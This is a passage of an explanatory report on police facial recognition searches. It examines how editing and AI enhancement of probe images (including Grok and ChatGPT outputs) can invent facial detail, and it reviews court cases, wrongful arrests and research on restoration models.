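On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR (2026) reported that users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" him, and that a picture of a bare-faced man spread within hours. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details, so a clear picture may be worthless for identifying anyone.

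Posts soon named the man as Steve Grove. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, traced the name and likeness to the owner of a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, who was not the agent. It is unclear whether anyone ran the picture through a face search before the name spread. Even an excellent face search engine would have been relying on a mouth and chin that Grok had made up.

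Invented detail can also make a picture of the right person look like someone else. In September 2025, X users asked Grok to enhance FBI pictures of the suspect in the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk. PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that published Tuquero's article, found that Grok had produced a different person and distorted the flag design on his shirt. People then compared the altered face with the mugshot of Tyler Robinson, whom police had arrested, and argued that the two were different men. They compared the pictures by eye, but a face recognition engine could also have failed to match the altered picture to Robinson.

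Police in Goodyear, Arizona, have used ChatGPT to turn suspect sketches into pictures that look like photographs. They had done so twice without making an arrest, according to Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*. The police consider the pictures investigative tools and not grounds for an arrest, as *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* reports. They published the pictures to attract tips, which is different from a face search, but KJZZ (2025) listed facial recognition among the further uses of AI under consideration. A face search with such a picture would have all the problems of a sketch search and would be harder to spot, because a ChatGPT portrait, with its skin texture and realistic lighting, is not obviously a drawing.

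*League City police to review policies* (Shay, 2026) reports that police in League City, Texas, used AI to alter a blurry booking photo of a woman they had already arrested, so the edit played no part in finding her. But booking photos often end up in police galleries, and if an altered one did, every later search of that gallery would compare its probe image with invented detail.

### What New York permits now

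The NYPD's facial recognition policy of 4 February 2026 rules out nearly all the techniques that Garvie described. The only edits it allows are brightness correction, cropping and rotation. It states that staff never make material changes to a probe image that would affect "biometric identifiers". It also defines the probe image as a picture of the unknown person, which excludes photos of lookalikes such as Woody Harrelson. If a picture is too poor to search with, the investigator who requested the search may send others.

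The policy instructs examiners to compare each candidate with "the probe image" but doesn't specify whether that means the original or the adjusted version. ASTM's standard for search images requires the original.

It is hard to tell when the older practices ended. A year before the new policy, Jerome Greco told the city council that the unit still photoshopped stills to make a result more likely (*Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society*, 2025). Greco, whose organisation defends people the NYPD arrests, gave no example of an edit. Cropping or brightening a picture in Photoshop would fit both his description and the policy.

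In 2025 a Manhattan judge, Valentina Morales, dismissed a protest case in which the fire department had run a search with Clearview AI. According to the ruling, as quoted by the Legal Aid Society (2025), officials then took the suspect's photograph from a driving licence database, altered his features and put the result in a photo line-up. They edited the line-up photo after the search, so a rule about probe images would not have prevented the edit.

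The NYPD says that its adjustments are minimal and that a match is only a lead. According to its policy, the department has never arrested anyone solely because of a face recognition result. Its rule on alterations also uses the word "never", so one documented counterexample since the rule took effect would disprove that claim. Finding one, or estimating how common heavy edits used to be, requires records that separate edited searches from the rest.

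Older NYPD records that Garvie obtained cover October 2011 to April 2017 and list 3,817 possible matches, 2,878 arrests and 5 misidentifications. That is about one error per 760 possible matches, counting only the errors that police noticed. Amnesty International's *USA* (2025), a press release about more than 2,700 NYPD documents, claims that the department stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 because the error rate was too high. Amnesty campaigns for a ban on facial recognition, and the press release does not give the rate. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a count of misidentifications that runs to 2017, unless the NYPD was recording how cases turned out but no longer testing accuracy.

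The department's public statistics are no more helpful. Council member Tiffany Cabán said at a February 2025 hearing that the NYPD had not updated them since 2019 and that they included no false positives, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025).

Better records may now exist. New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, requires the NYPD to adopt a policy under which staff describe and date every modification and keep copies of all modified images. An outsider with access to these records could count the heavy edits made since then. The NYPD's February 2026 policy, revised to comply with a separate law, does not mention them, though the department may have put the rule in another document. The 2025 law also requires an annual public audit that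 reports the number of search requests, possible matches, rejected images and searches without a match, but the audit does not have to include how many images staff edited or how they edited them.

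## The case that a lead needs no audit because people check it

Police and prosecutors often reply that gaps in these records do little harm because a face search produces only a lead. Under a leads-only policy, officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone the search names. That evidence should expose a wrong name, however the operator prepared the picture. On this view, a search is like an anonymous tip, which detectives follow without knowing how the caller got the information.

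### What New Jersey officials argued

New Jersey officials made this argument at length in *State v. Miles*, a murder prosecution in which the defence asked for details of a face search. *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* (Signorelli, 2025) gives the prosecution's account. In June 2021 someone shot and killed Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City. The next day a confidential informant watched street camera footage and recognised a man known as "Fat Daddy". The informant also gave the man's Instagram name, his address and a description of his girlfriend's car.

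An officer saved a photo from the Instagram profile and ran it through a regional police search system, which returned Tybear Miles as a possible match. The informant confirmed from a mugshot that Miles was Fat Daddy. Police then showed footage or stills to Miles's sister, his ex-girlfriend and a man from the neighbourhood. All three recognised him, and police charged him the next day.

Signorelli argues that the search was irrelevant because the informant's details would have led police to Miles anyway, the three later witnesses never saw a picture from the search, and the prosecution will not mention it to the jury. Disler and Reilly (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police*, compare the search to an informant, whose identity New Jersey law protects unless the defendant shows a strong need for it. They also stress that disclosure would burden police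 forces, which don't own the software. Small forces may lack the staff to answer broad requests, and vendors might stop supplying police if a court could order them to reveal their source code.

The cost argument is convincing for source code. Signorelli (2026) points out in *Letter in Lieu of Brief* that King, who filed his own brief in the case, thought the code "would not be particularly useful" because people cannot readily interpret the neural networks. But the argument is weak for edits, since sending the defence an original picture and any edited copies costs almost nothing.

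The officials largely accept this, so their position is narrower than the claim that a lead needs no audit. Signorelli agrees in the letter that the prosecution should hand over the police report, the probe image and the candidate list. The state's Attorney General called it prudent to disclose which image police submitted and what matches they found, according to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026). The court ordered the prosecution to disclose how police had used the search. Disler and Reilly would let defendants ask whether a lead came from enhanced footage, and they list enhancement of a suspect's photograph among the rare reasons for opening up the software itself.

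It is not known whether anyone edited the Miles probe image. The police report, as Signorelli summarises it, mentions only that an officer saved it as a JPEG. But the prosecution handed over results from what appear to be two searches. One ranked Miles eighth out of ten, and the other put five pictures of him in the first five places. A different crop, gallery or engine could explain the difference. The defence could not tell which of these it was, and the state police found no record of a request.

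### What the checker looks at

A leads-only policy can replace an audit only if the person checking the candidate sees the original image and judges it without being influenced by the search, and if police catch any mistake before it harms someone.

Miles comes close to meeting the condition about the image. His sister and ex-girlfriend looked at stills from the shop's camera, and people are good at recognising faces they know well. Their evidence is strong on whether Miles was in those stills, however police found them. It is weaker on whether he committed the murder because, as Fasciale notes, the stills were taken about ninety minutes before the shooting and no witness identified Miles as the gunman.

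Usually, though, the person checking the lead is a detective or examiner who has never met the candidate. If a detective receives a retouched probe image and a mugshot, the two may look alike partly because of the retouching. ASTM's standard addresses this by requiring a comparison with the unedited image, but a department can adopt a leads-only policy without adopting that standard.

Strangers' faces are hard to match even when people have the original image. Burton, White and McNeill (2010), in *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*, showed 194 people 40 pairs of clear, front-facing photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. The participants were right about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Security footage is usually much worse than those photographs.

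Checking a candidate list is harder still, because the software has filled it with similar faces. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to decide whether any face on a list from a system that screens passport applications belonged to the person in the application photo. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* cites this study in the Miles case. The study supports having trained examiners review candidates, but not the assumption that any officer who looks at two pictures provides a useful check.

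### How a suggestion sways the judgement

In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label with a decision on whether the faces matched, supposedly made by a computer or by another person. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, regardless of the supposed source. The labels didn't change how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but a "match" label made them more willing to call two faces the same.

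A second reviewer who knows what the first one decided is in much the same position. Training slides from Courthouse Libraries BC, a legal library service in Canada, advise lawyers to ask whether the person who verified a match was "blind" to the first reviewer's decision. The supervisor in the Robert Williams search received the examiner's choice for approval, and so was not blind to it.

Police often turn to an eyewitness instead. In a photo lineup, the witness sees the suspect's photograph alongside photographs of "fillers", people police know to be innocent. Witnesses make many mistakes even when no face search is involved. According to the same slides, 24% of witnesses in 6,734 real lineups picked a filler. *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2025 article by Rouse in the *Denver Law Review*, puts the figure at about 37%. Both cite the same 2020 review, and the higher figure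 appears to leave out witnesses who picked nobody.

Those mistakes are tolerable in an ordinary lineup because a witness who makes one is no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any given filler. With six photographs, he should get about a sixth of the mistaken picks. A face search removes this protection because the software has gone through perhaps millions of people to find those who look most like the culprit, while the fillers only have to fit a general description. If the search has found the wrong man, he may well look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

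In an invented example, witnesses pick the culprit 64% of the time when he is in the lineup and pick an innocent person 48% of the time when he is not.

| How police found the suspect | Share of mistaken picks that fall on an innocent suspect | Chance that a witness picks him if he is innocent | Chance that he is guilty if picked, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to his looks | One sixth | 8% | 89% |
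| Face search | Two thirds | 32% | 67% |

In the first row, a witness is eight times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one (64 ÷ 8), and in the second only twice as likely (64 ÷ 32). The witness may be equally careful and confident in both. The identification still adds something to the search result, but much less than a jury would probably assume.

If an operator pasted a stranger's chin into the probe image, the search may return someone who looks less like the culprit. A witness who saw the culprit in person could then be a better check on the search than usual, but one who saw only the edited picture would be a worse check.

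Police could try to make a lineup fairer by choosing fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. But Rouse cites research in which fillers from a large face database looked so similar that witnesses identified the real culprit less often. Evidence that doesn't depend on faces, such as a phone's location or a work rota, avoids the problem.

### Witness-washing

The prosecution can also leave the search out of its case once a witness has picked someone. Rouse, who teaches at New York University's law school, calls this "witness-washing". Police use an algorithm to find a candidate, a person then makes a decision based on its output, and the prosecution presents that decision as if no algorithm had been involved.

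Rouse's main example is *Lynch v. State*, a Florida drug case. Detectives had photographed a man who sold them crack cocaine, and an analyst ran a search with the picture. She said in pretrial questioning that the software had given Lynch's photo one star. She did not know how many stars were possible or what one star meant. At the trial, a detective testified that he had obtained Lynch's name "through investigation" and had then looked at pictures of him in a "known database". Two detectives identified Lynch in court as the seller. The jury never heard about the search, so it had no reason to ask whether anyone had edited the photograph beforehand, and Rouse does not mention whether anyone did.

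Keeping a facial recognition search out of the trial can protect the defendant from jurors who would mistake a similarity score for a probability. But it also keeps jurors from taking into account that a witness chose from a lineup built around a lookalike. Some courts have shown little interest in this problem. In 2017 a Maryland appeals court wrote of the technology's role in an investigation that "reliability does not matter", because the computer's identification was not evidence in court.

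*Lynch* shows that witness-washing happens, but it is hard to say how often. Rouse claims that prosecutors have presented "tens or hundreds of thousands of cases" in this way, though he also writes that the number of affected cases is currently impossible to determine. His figure is inferred from how often police search, and many searches never lead to a prosecution.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

A Kentucky lawsuit concerns police who allegedly made no further check of a face-search lead. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, with what seemed to be a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused and the man left. According to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, a newsletter's summary of the case (Uniting Now, 2026), Florence detective Ryan Kilmer took a screenshot from the bank's security camera and ran a face search with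 it. The software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of another man.

Kilmer concluded that the suspect was Osorio. The lawsuit does not explain how he chose between the two results. It alleges that the two men had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match. Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

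On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, had argued that no clearly established law applied.

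The judge also saw "good reason" to think that the court that issued the arrest warrant would have refused it if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit this early generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove them.

According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police had a leads-only policy, under which a search result could not establish a suspect's identity by itself. If the allegations are true, the policy did not prevent the arrest. It is also not publicly known whether Kilmer or the software cropped, brightened or otherwise changed the screenshot before the search. A full account of how Kilmer reached his conclusion would have to include that information.

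Porcha Woodruff's case against a Detroit officer ended differently. Police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search matched her and a witness picked her from a photo lineup. The victim had not described the carjacker as pregnant. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit. One difference is that Detroit had a witness, while Florence allegedly did not. If courts treat such a lineup as independent corroboration, it may protect an officer from liability while giving an innocent suspect little protection from arrest.

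### The record of wrongful arrests

The known cases vary widely in how police checked the match, and in most of them the preparation of the probe image remains unknown.

| Person | Check after the search | Known harm | Did anyone edit the probe image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | A supervisor approved the examiner's choice | Arrest | Yes, an examiner cropped it |
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | A detective replied "that's him" | Ten days in jail | Yes, according to Reisman |
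| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | Photo lineup | 10 or 11 hours in jail | Not known |
| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland | Not known | Six months in jail | Not known |
| Robert Dillon, Florida | Photo lineup | Arrest | Not known |
| Jason Killinger, Nevada | Not known | Hours of detention | Not known |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | None, according to his lawsuit | Jail, and charges until 2025 | Not known |

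The ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* reports that Maryland police obtained a warrant for Williams, who had never been to the state, after a search with an image from a bank's security camera. She was arrested in Oklahoma in June 2021. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* adds that police concealed their reliance on the search when they applied for the warrant. Killinger was arrested at a Reno casino in September 2023 after the casino's system reported a "100% match", a phrase quoted in IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*.

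In Dillon's case, police had good evidence against the match and allegedly did not disclose it. A restaurant employee in Jacksonville Beach picked him from a lineup, but an employee had also called the suspect a regular customer, and Dillon lived five hours away. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* claims that police did not tell the court this. According to the ACLU of Florida, a search of licence-plate cameras had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. The ACLU represents Dillon, and the police have yet to answer many of these claims at trial.

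The lawsuit also covers the arrest of another Florida man, Burgess, for fraud and theft. Officers allegedly relied on the search despite a leads-only policy, according to *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026) by Ban the Cams, which campaigns against such surveillance. It is also unknown whether anyone edited the picture in his case.

Published counts of wrongful arrests differ. In June 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the American total at "at least eight", while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported "over a dozen". The ACLU gives the most specific figure, counting Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after police relied on an incorrect search result. As of December 2026, fourteen is best read as a minimum, and it may not include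 every case in the table.

The true number is probably higher, because a wrongful arrest is counted only if someone learns that police used a search. The known victims also had unusually strong evidence in their favour. Dillon lived hours from the crime, Osorio lived in another state, and Woodruff was visibly pregnant. A lookalike who lived near the crime and was home alone at the time would find it much harder to prove the mistake.

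Defenders of leads-only policies could argue that Osorio's case did not need an expert in image processing, because checking where he was on 30 August would have cleared him. They would be right, and ordinary police work would probably prevent more wrongful arrests than any record of edits. But when detectives cannot find an alibi or a phone record, they have to decide how much weight the search result deserves, and for that they need to know how much of the face came from the camera rather than from editing.

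### Correct leads

A list of failures also leaves out the successes. In 2024 a Minnesota court excluded face recognition evidence from a trial but accepted that searches could help to solve cases "that would otherwise have gone unsolved", as Signorelli quotes it. The court seems to have had in mind cases such as a murder investigation with no other leads.

Nobody can compare those successes with the fourteen wrongful arrests, because police rarely publish how many leads were correct, though they sometimes publish how many searches they run. Rouse cites at least 22,000 searches by the NYPD between 2016 and 2019, at least 60,000 by federal agencies as of 2023, and 8,000 a month at one point in Pinellas County, Florida. Fourteen wrongful arrests in 100,000 searches would be about one in 7,000, but that isn't the error rate of leads, because many searches produce no usable candidate and many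 candidates are never arrested. The NYPD's older counts of arrests and misidentifications come closer to measuring that rate, but an arrest does not prove that the lead was right.

Even a complete count of correct leads could hide a problem with edited pictures. Suppose that 1 in 500 leads from lightly cropped pictures and 1 in 20 from heavily edited ones are wrong, and that heavily edited pictures produce 2% of all leads. The overall error rate would be about 1 in 340 (0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003). A police chief could reasonably call that a good record, even though leads from heavily edited pictures would be 25 times as likely to be wrong as the rest.

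## Whether enhancing a face image improves the search

No police force appears to have published error rates for leads from edited pictures. But researchers have run face recognition on poor photographs before and after enhancement, with results ranging from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 59. The outcome depends mainly on the enhancement software, what is wrong with the pictures, how the researchers measure success and who decides which pictures to enhance.

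### How restoration software fills in a face

Developers usually train a restoration model by shrinking, blurring or compressing copies of sharp photographs and training the model to turn each copy back into its original. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same small picture, so the copy does not determine which face it came from. The model learns to produce a face that is likely given the detail that remains.

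The model may have to add a great deal to the image. In tests for *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026) shrank faces from 128 by 128 pixels to 16 by 16, so the restored face has 64 pixels for every one in the shrunken image.

CodeFormer, a restoration model that several research groups have tested, uses a learned set of building blocks for high-quality faces, called a codebook. It extracts features from the damaged picture, predicts which blocks fit them and draws a face from those blocks. Diffusion models instead start with random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by the damaged picture. Because the noise is random, the same picture can produce several slightly different faces. Dos Santos and colleagues' method generates two faces and averages them.

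Adding a likely detail to a blurred face can make the search worse. Suppose a blurred picture could show either a man with a straight nose or a man with a slightly bent one, and 80% of the training faces that fit the blur have straight noses. A model that always draws the more likely nose will draw a straight one for both men. The blurred nose gave the matching engine little evidence about either man, but the sharp one counts in favour of the straight-nosed man even when the camera filmed the other.

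Enhancement can also remove small marks, since a mole two pixels wide looks much like camera noise. In *IConFace* (2026), a new restoration method preserved 160 of the 167 localised facial traits checked, and the next best method preserved 154. In one example, the competing methods weakened or dropped some of the three moles on a person's cheek. But the new method uses other photographs of the same person as a guide, and police looking for an unknown person seldom have any, and could search with those instead if they did.

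Even a strong restoration model makes mistakes on very poor pictures. *HDRFace* (2026) reports failures that include slightly shifted eye shapes, over-smoothed skin and invented detail around the teeth and the corners of the eyes. Ordinary noise removal can also erase identifying detail. In *TeLL-Me what you can't see* (2025), Cavasin, Biasetton and colleagues limited one noise-removal method to 200 rounds because more rounds removed wrinkles and freckles.

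A restored picture can look more like the true face and still be harder to identify. Dos Santos and colleagues tested GFPGAN, another restoration model, on surveillance pictures of 90 people, which they had shrunk further. On a standard measure of visual difference, GFPGAN's pictures were closer to the full-resolution originals than the unrestored ones (0.26 against 0.32, where 0 means identical). Yet restoration reduced the share of searches in which the right person came first from 31.1% to 17.8%.

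### Restoring the faces in a lineup

In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (December 2025), Justin Norman and Hany Farid tested restoration on a much larger scale, with a collection of 491,414 pictures from the web, mostly of celebrities. For each source picture, an engine had to pick out another photograph of the same person from a lineup that also contained five lookalikes. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

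They used two well-known face recognition engines, ArcFace and FaceNet, and three restoration tools. NextFace builds a three-dimensional model of the face, which software can then turn to the front. CFR-GAN produces a flat, front-facing image and fills in hidden parts of the face. CodeFormer then sharpens the output of either tool.

| Treatment of the lineup pictures | ArcFace accuracy | FaceNet accuracy |
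|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer, for selected lineups only | 92.8% | 84.4% |

Every tool reduced accuracy when the researchers applied it to all the lineups, and with NextFace, FaceNet's accuracy was not far above chance. The same edit also affected the engines differently, which fits ASTM's advice that effects vary between systems. For example, adding CodeFormer after CFR-GAN raised FaceNet's accuracy by 10 points but lowered ArcFace's by nearly 3.

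The much better results in the last row of the table depend on knowing exactly which lineups to restore. For FaceNet's 84.4%, the researchers restored only the 27.0% of lineups that they already knew had failed. Restoration fixed 42.1% of these, adding 11.4 points to the original 73.0%.

ArcFace's 92.8% also appears to assume perfect knowledge of which lineups will fail, although Norman and Farid attribute it to a classifier, a program that predicts this from a picture. ArcFace failed on 10.5% of lineups, and restoration fixed 31.9% of those. Adding these 3.3 points to the 89.5% that had already succeeded gives 92.8% without any classifier.

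The gain appears much smaller in their account of the classifier's own test. The classifier correctly flagged 3,178 failures, about half of the total, and restoration fixed 221 of them. It also flagged 292 successful lineups, 31 of which failed after restoration. The net gain of 190 lineups raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on the test set of 48,965 pictures.

The paper is also inconsistent about how often restoration makes successful lineups fail. According to the text, 60% of ArcFace's successes turn into failures, which would have cut accuracy to about 39% if everything were restored (0.40 × 89.5 + 3.3 ≈ 39). The 77.8% in the table implies that only about 17% of successes failed, which fits the rest of the results better.

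The set-up also differs from police work because Norman and Farid restored the lineup pictures but not the source picture, whereas police edit the probe image but not the gallery. In the lineups, restoration could make the right person and the lookalikes more similar to each other, because CFR-GAN blurs the texture of every face it redraws. Editing the probe image changes only one side of each comparison, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in this experiment.

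### A large gain on artificial damage

*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest improvement. Dubai Police funded the work, and three of the five researchers work in its forensic department. The researchers describe selecting two photographs of each of 3,000 people from a standard research collection. They damaged one of each pair in seven ways, including blur, noise and repeated JPEG compression.

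The researchers then restored the damaged pictures with Flux.1 Kontext, a diffusion model for editing images, and an add-on for faces. Their written instructions included preserving the person's identity and producing an "ultra-high-definition portrait". They used ArcFace to compare each result with the person's second photograph and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 as a success. Overall accuracy rose from 29.1% to 84.5%. For blurred pictures it rose from 4.8% to 90.5%, and for repeatedly compressed ones from 4.8% to 52.4%.

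Every score for a single type of picture is a multiple of 1/21, after rounding. For example, 4.8% is 1 in 21, 52.4% is 11 in 21 and 90.5% is 19 in 21. With 3,000 people in each category, most scores should fall between these multiples. If each score came from only 21 trials, the margins of error would be much wider than the paper reports. A result of 11 in 21 is compatible with a true success rate from about 32% to 72%.

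The eight baseline scores also average 31.0%, not the 29.1% given in the same table. Those eight include the undamaged originals, which scored 100% before and after restoration. Without them, the average would rise from 21.1% to 82.3%, an even larger gain.

A police search compares the probe image with thousands or millions of different people, but the paper does not report a false match rate for a large gallery. It does report that precision, the share of declared matches that were correct, rose from 87.6% to 98.1%. However, precision depends on how many of the comparisons involved two different people, and the paper does not give that number.

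The high threshold may also explain part of the gain. A damaged picture that scored 0.6 against the right person counted as a failure even if everyone else scored lower. In that case, a system that returns a ranked list would have put the right person first without any restoration.

### Real surveillance pictures

Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that real forensic pictures often have several kinds of damage at once. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested such pictures in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, using 1,581 images of 130 people from an indoor security camera. Many showed faces that were blurred, partly hidden or looking down. Without enhancement, the search ranked the right person first 62.6% of the time. The table gives this rate after restoration with each of four models.

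| Restoration model | As released | Tuned on artificially damaged photos | Tuned on real camera pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFormer | 57.7% | 59.2% | 40.2% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.5% | 67.5% | 62.8% |
| TSD-SR | 64.5% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| PiSA-SR | 64.8% | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The best model that a police force could download ready-made gained 2.2 points, or about 34 of 1,581 pictures. CodeFormer lost about 78. Tuning on artificially damaged photographs helped all four models, but tuning on real camera pictures mostly made them much worse. The researchers had taken the sharp photographs separately, so the two pictures of each person did not line up. A model trained on such pairs can learn to change the face instead of only removing the damage.

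The gains from tuning may be overstated, because the models may have learned from the faces of people in the test set. Das and colleagues describe the training and test sets as containing different people, but their training pictures come from 223 folders, and the whole dataset has only 223 people.

Enhancement clearly helped with some pictures. In one search, the closest match to the unedited face was the wrong person, at a distance of 0.93. After restoration with TSD-SR, the closest match was the right person, at 0.76.

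OSAC's January 2026 document on generative tools, which NIST hosts, includes an example in which enhancement made the search worse. A search with an unedited security camera picture returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After generative software had enlarged and sharpened the picture, the mugshot was no longer on the candidate list. The software had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth. This is a single case, reported without exact scores or search settings, so it can't be used to estimate how often enhancement removes the right person from the list.

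Some cameras alter even the "original" image. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,004 faces collected with three Huawei and Hikvision cameras that automatically enhance faces in poor conditions. In the mode the researchers used, the cameras saved only the face regions. ASTM requires examiners to compare candidates with the unedited image, but this rule offers less protection if the camera has already edited the original.

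Jiang and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate the pictures, including whether the faces looked unnatural or contained invented features. Viewers can probably spot a distorted eye, but they are unlikely to notice a natural-looking nose that is the wrong shape.

### Several frames instead of one

A second picture of the same person can add evidence about who they are, which editing a single picture cannot do. If a camera's noise varies independently from frame to frame, averaging five frames reduces the noise to about 45% of its original size (1/√5).

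The method from dos Santos and colleagues makes use of this by turning several frames into face vectors, averaging them, applying a learned correction and using the result to guide the restoration of one frame. On the surveillance pictures that GFPGAN had made worse, this method put the right person first in 52.2% of searches, compared with 31.1% for unrestored pictures. The extra frames explain only part of that gain, because an earlier diffusion method from the same group reached 47.1% with one frame. The same recognition network, AdaFace, was used to guide the restoration and to score the results, so searches with another vendor's engine might improve less.

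A simpler approach is to blend several pictures of a face into one. *Enhancing CCTV* (2018) reports that averaging pixelated pictures substantially improved identification. The tests included a commercial system for forensic searches and a set of 7,980 passport photographs. People comparing faces by eye also did better with the averages, according to *Combining Multiple CCTV Images Could Help Catch Suspects*, a University of Lincoln press release reprinted by Lab Manager. Kay Ritchie, a psychologist at the university, led the study.

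If an operator includes a frame of somebody else when averaging, the blended face is partly a stranger's. Averaging also can't remove a flaw that every frame shares. In the Robert Williams search, the examiner used one of the three stills police had. All three came from the same video, so they may have had the same shadows and camera angle. The other four videos might have been more useful if they showed the thief's face.

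### Clear pictures and false matches

Many of these experiments measure how often the right person ranks first when that person is always in the gallery, the set of faces being searched. That measure can miss an increase in false matches. Suppose a system returns every face that scores at least 0.6. Before enhancement, the right person scores 0.55 and the most similar stranger 0.52, so the search returns nobody. If enhancement adds 0.1 to both scores, the search returns both people, with the right person still first. But if the right person is not in the gallery, the search with the enhanced image returns only the stranger, which is a false match.

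OSAC warns that generative tools may produce such high-scoring strangers, though it does not estimate how often. It also points out that a model's training data can influence the apparent age or race of a restored face, which may lead the search to favour people of the wrong age or race.

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, studied false matches directly, but used degraded pictures rather than enhanced ones. They generated 50,000 artificial faces and drew galleries of 167 from them. In each of 256 rounds, they searched for 83 people who were in the gallery and 84 who were not. The face recognition model ArcFace missed more people as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common when picture quality was close to its best, although very bright or low-contrast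 pictures could also produce many. Error rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women.

The researchers suggest that clear pictures raise the scores of both the right person and the wrong people. If so, a search with a blurred picture that has been enhanced enough to be clear to the engine could return some strangers along with the right person.

These results seem to conflict with what vendors told King, that false matches become more likely when a face is very small. The engines may behave differently. The artificial faces may also be less varied than real ones, because Cuellar and colleagues used a setting that tends to reduce variety. Each gallery held only 167 faces, so the study cannot show what would happen in a search of millions.

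Another way to deal with a poor picture is to make the candidate list longer. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (Siddiqui and Rafi, 2026) proposes a system that estimates its uncertainty, u, about each picture. It then returns κ × u faces, rounded up, where κ is a number the developers set using test searches. If κ is 20, the system returns 5 faces for a clear picture with an uncertainty of 0.25 and 40 for a poor one with an uncertainty of 2.

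To set κ, the developers run n test searches and choose the smallest value for which

observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α.

Here α is the highest miss rate they will accept, and δ is the chance that the true rate exceeds α. With 1,000 test searches and δ at 0.1, the square root adds a margin of about 3.4 percentage points, so the system must miss no more than about 1.6% in testing to meet a 5% limit. On pictures of 100 Indian film actors, Siddiqui and Rafi's system met the 5% target with lists averaging about ten faces.

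The guarantee holds only if the person is in the gallery and real searches resemble the test searches. Pictures of film actors may be a poor guide to security footage. The guarantee also covers misses but not false matches, and a longer list gives an examiner more strangers to choose from. Because the system restores each picture before it estimates the uncertainty, a sharp but wrong face could get a low uncertainty and a short list.

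### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the experiments changed one factor and kept the others nearly constant, which makes it easier to see where the disagreement comes from.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Effect of restoration |
|---|---|---|
| The restoration model | Real security camera pictures and one engine, in the test by Das and colleagues | CodeFormer lost 4.9 points, PiSA-SR gained 2.2 |
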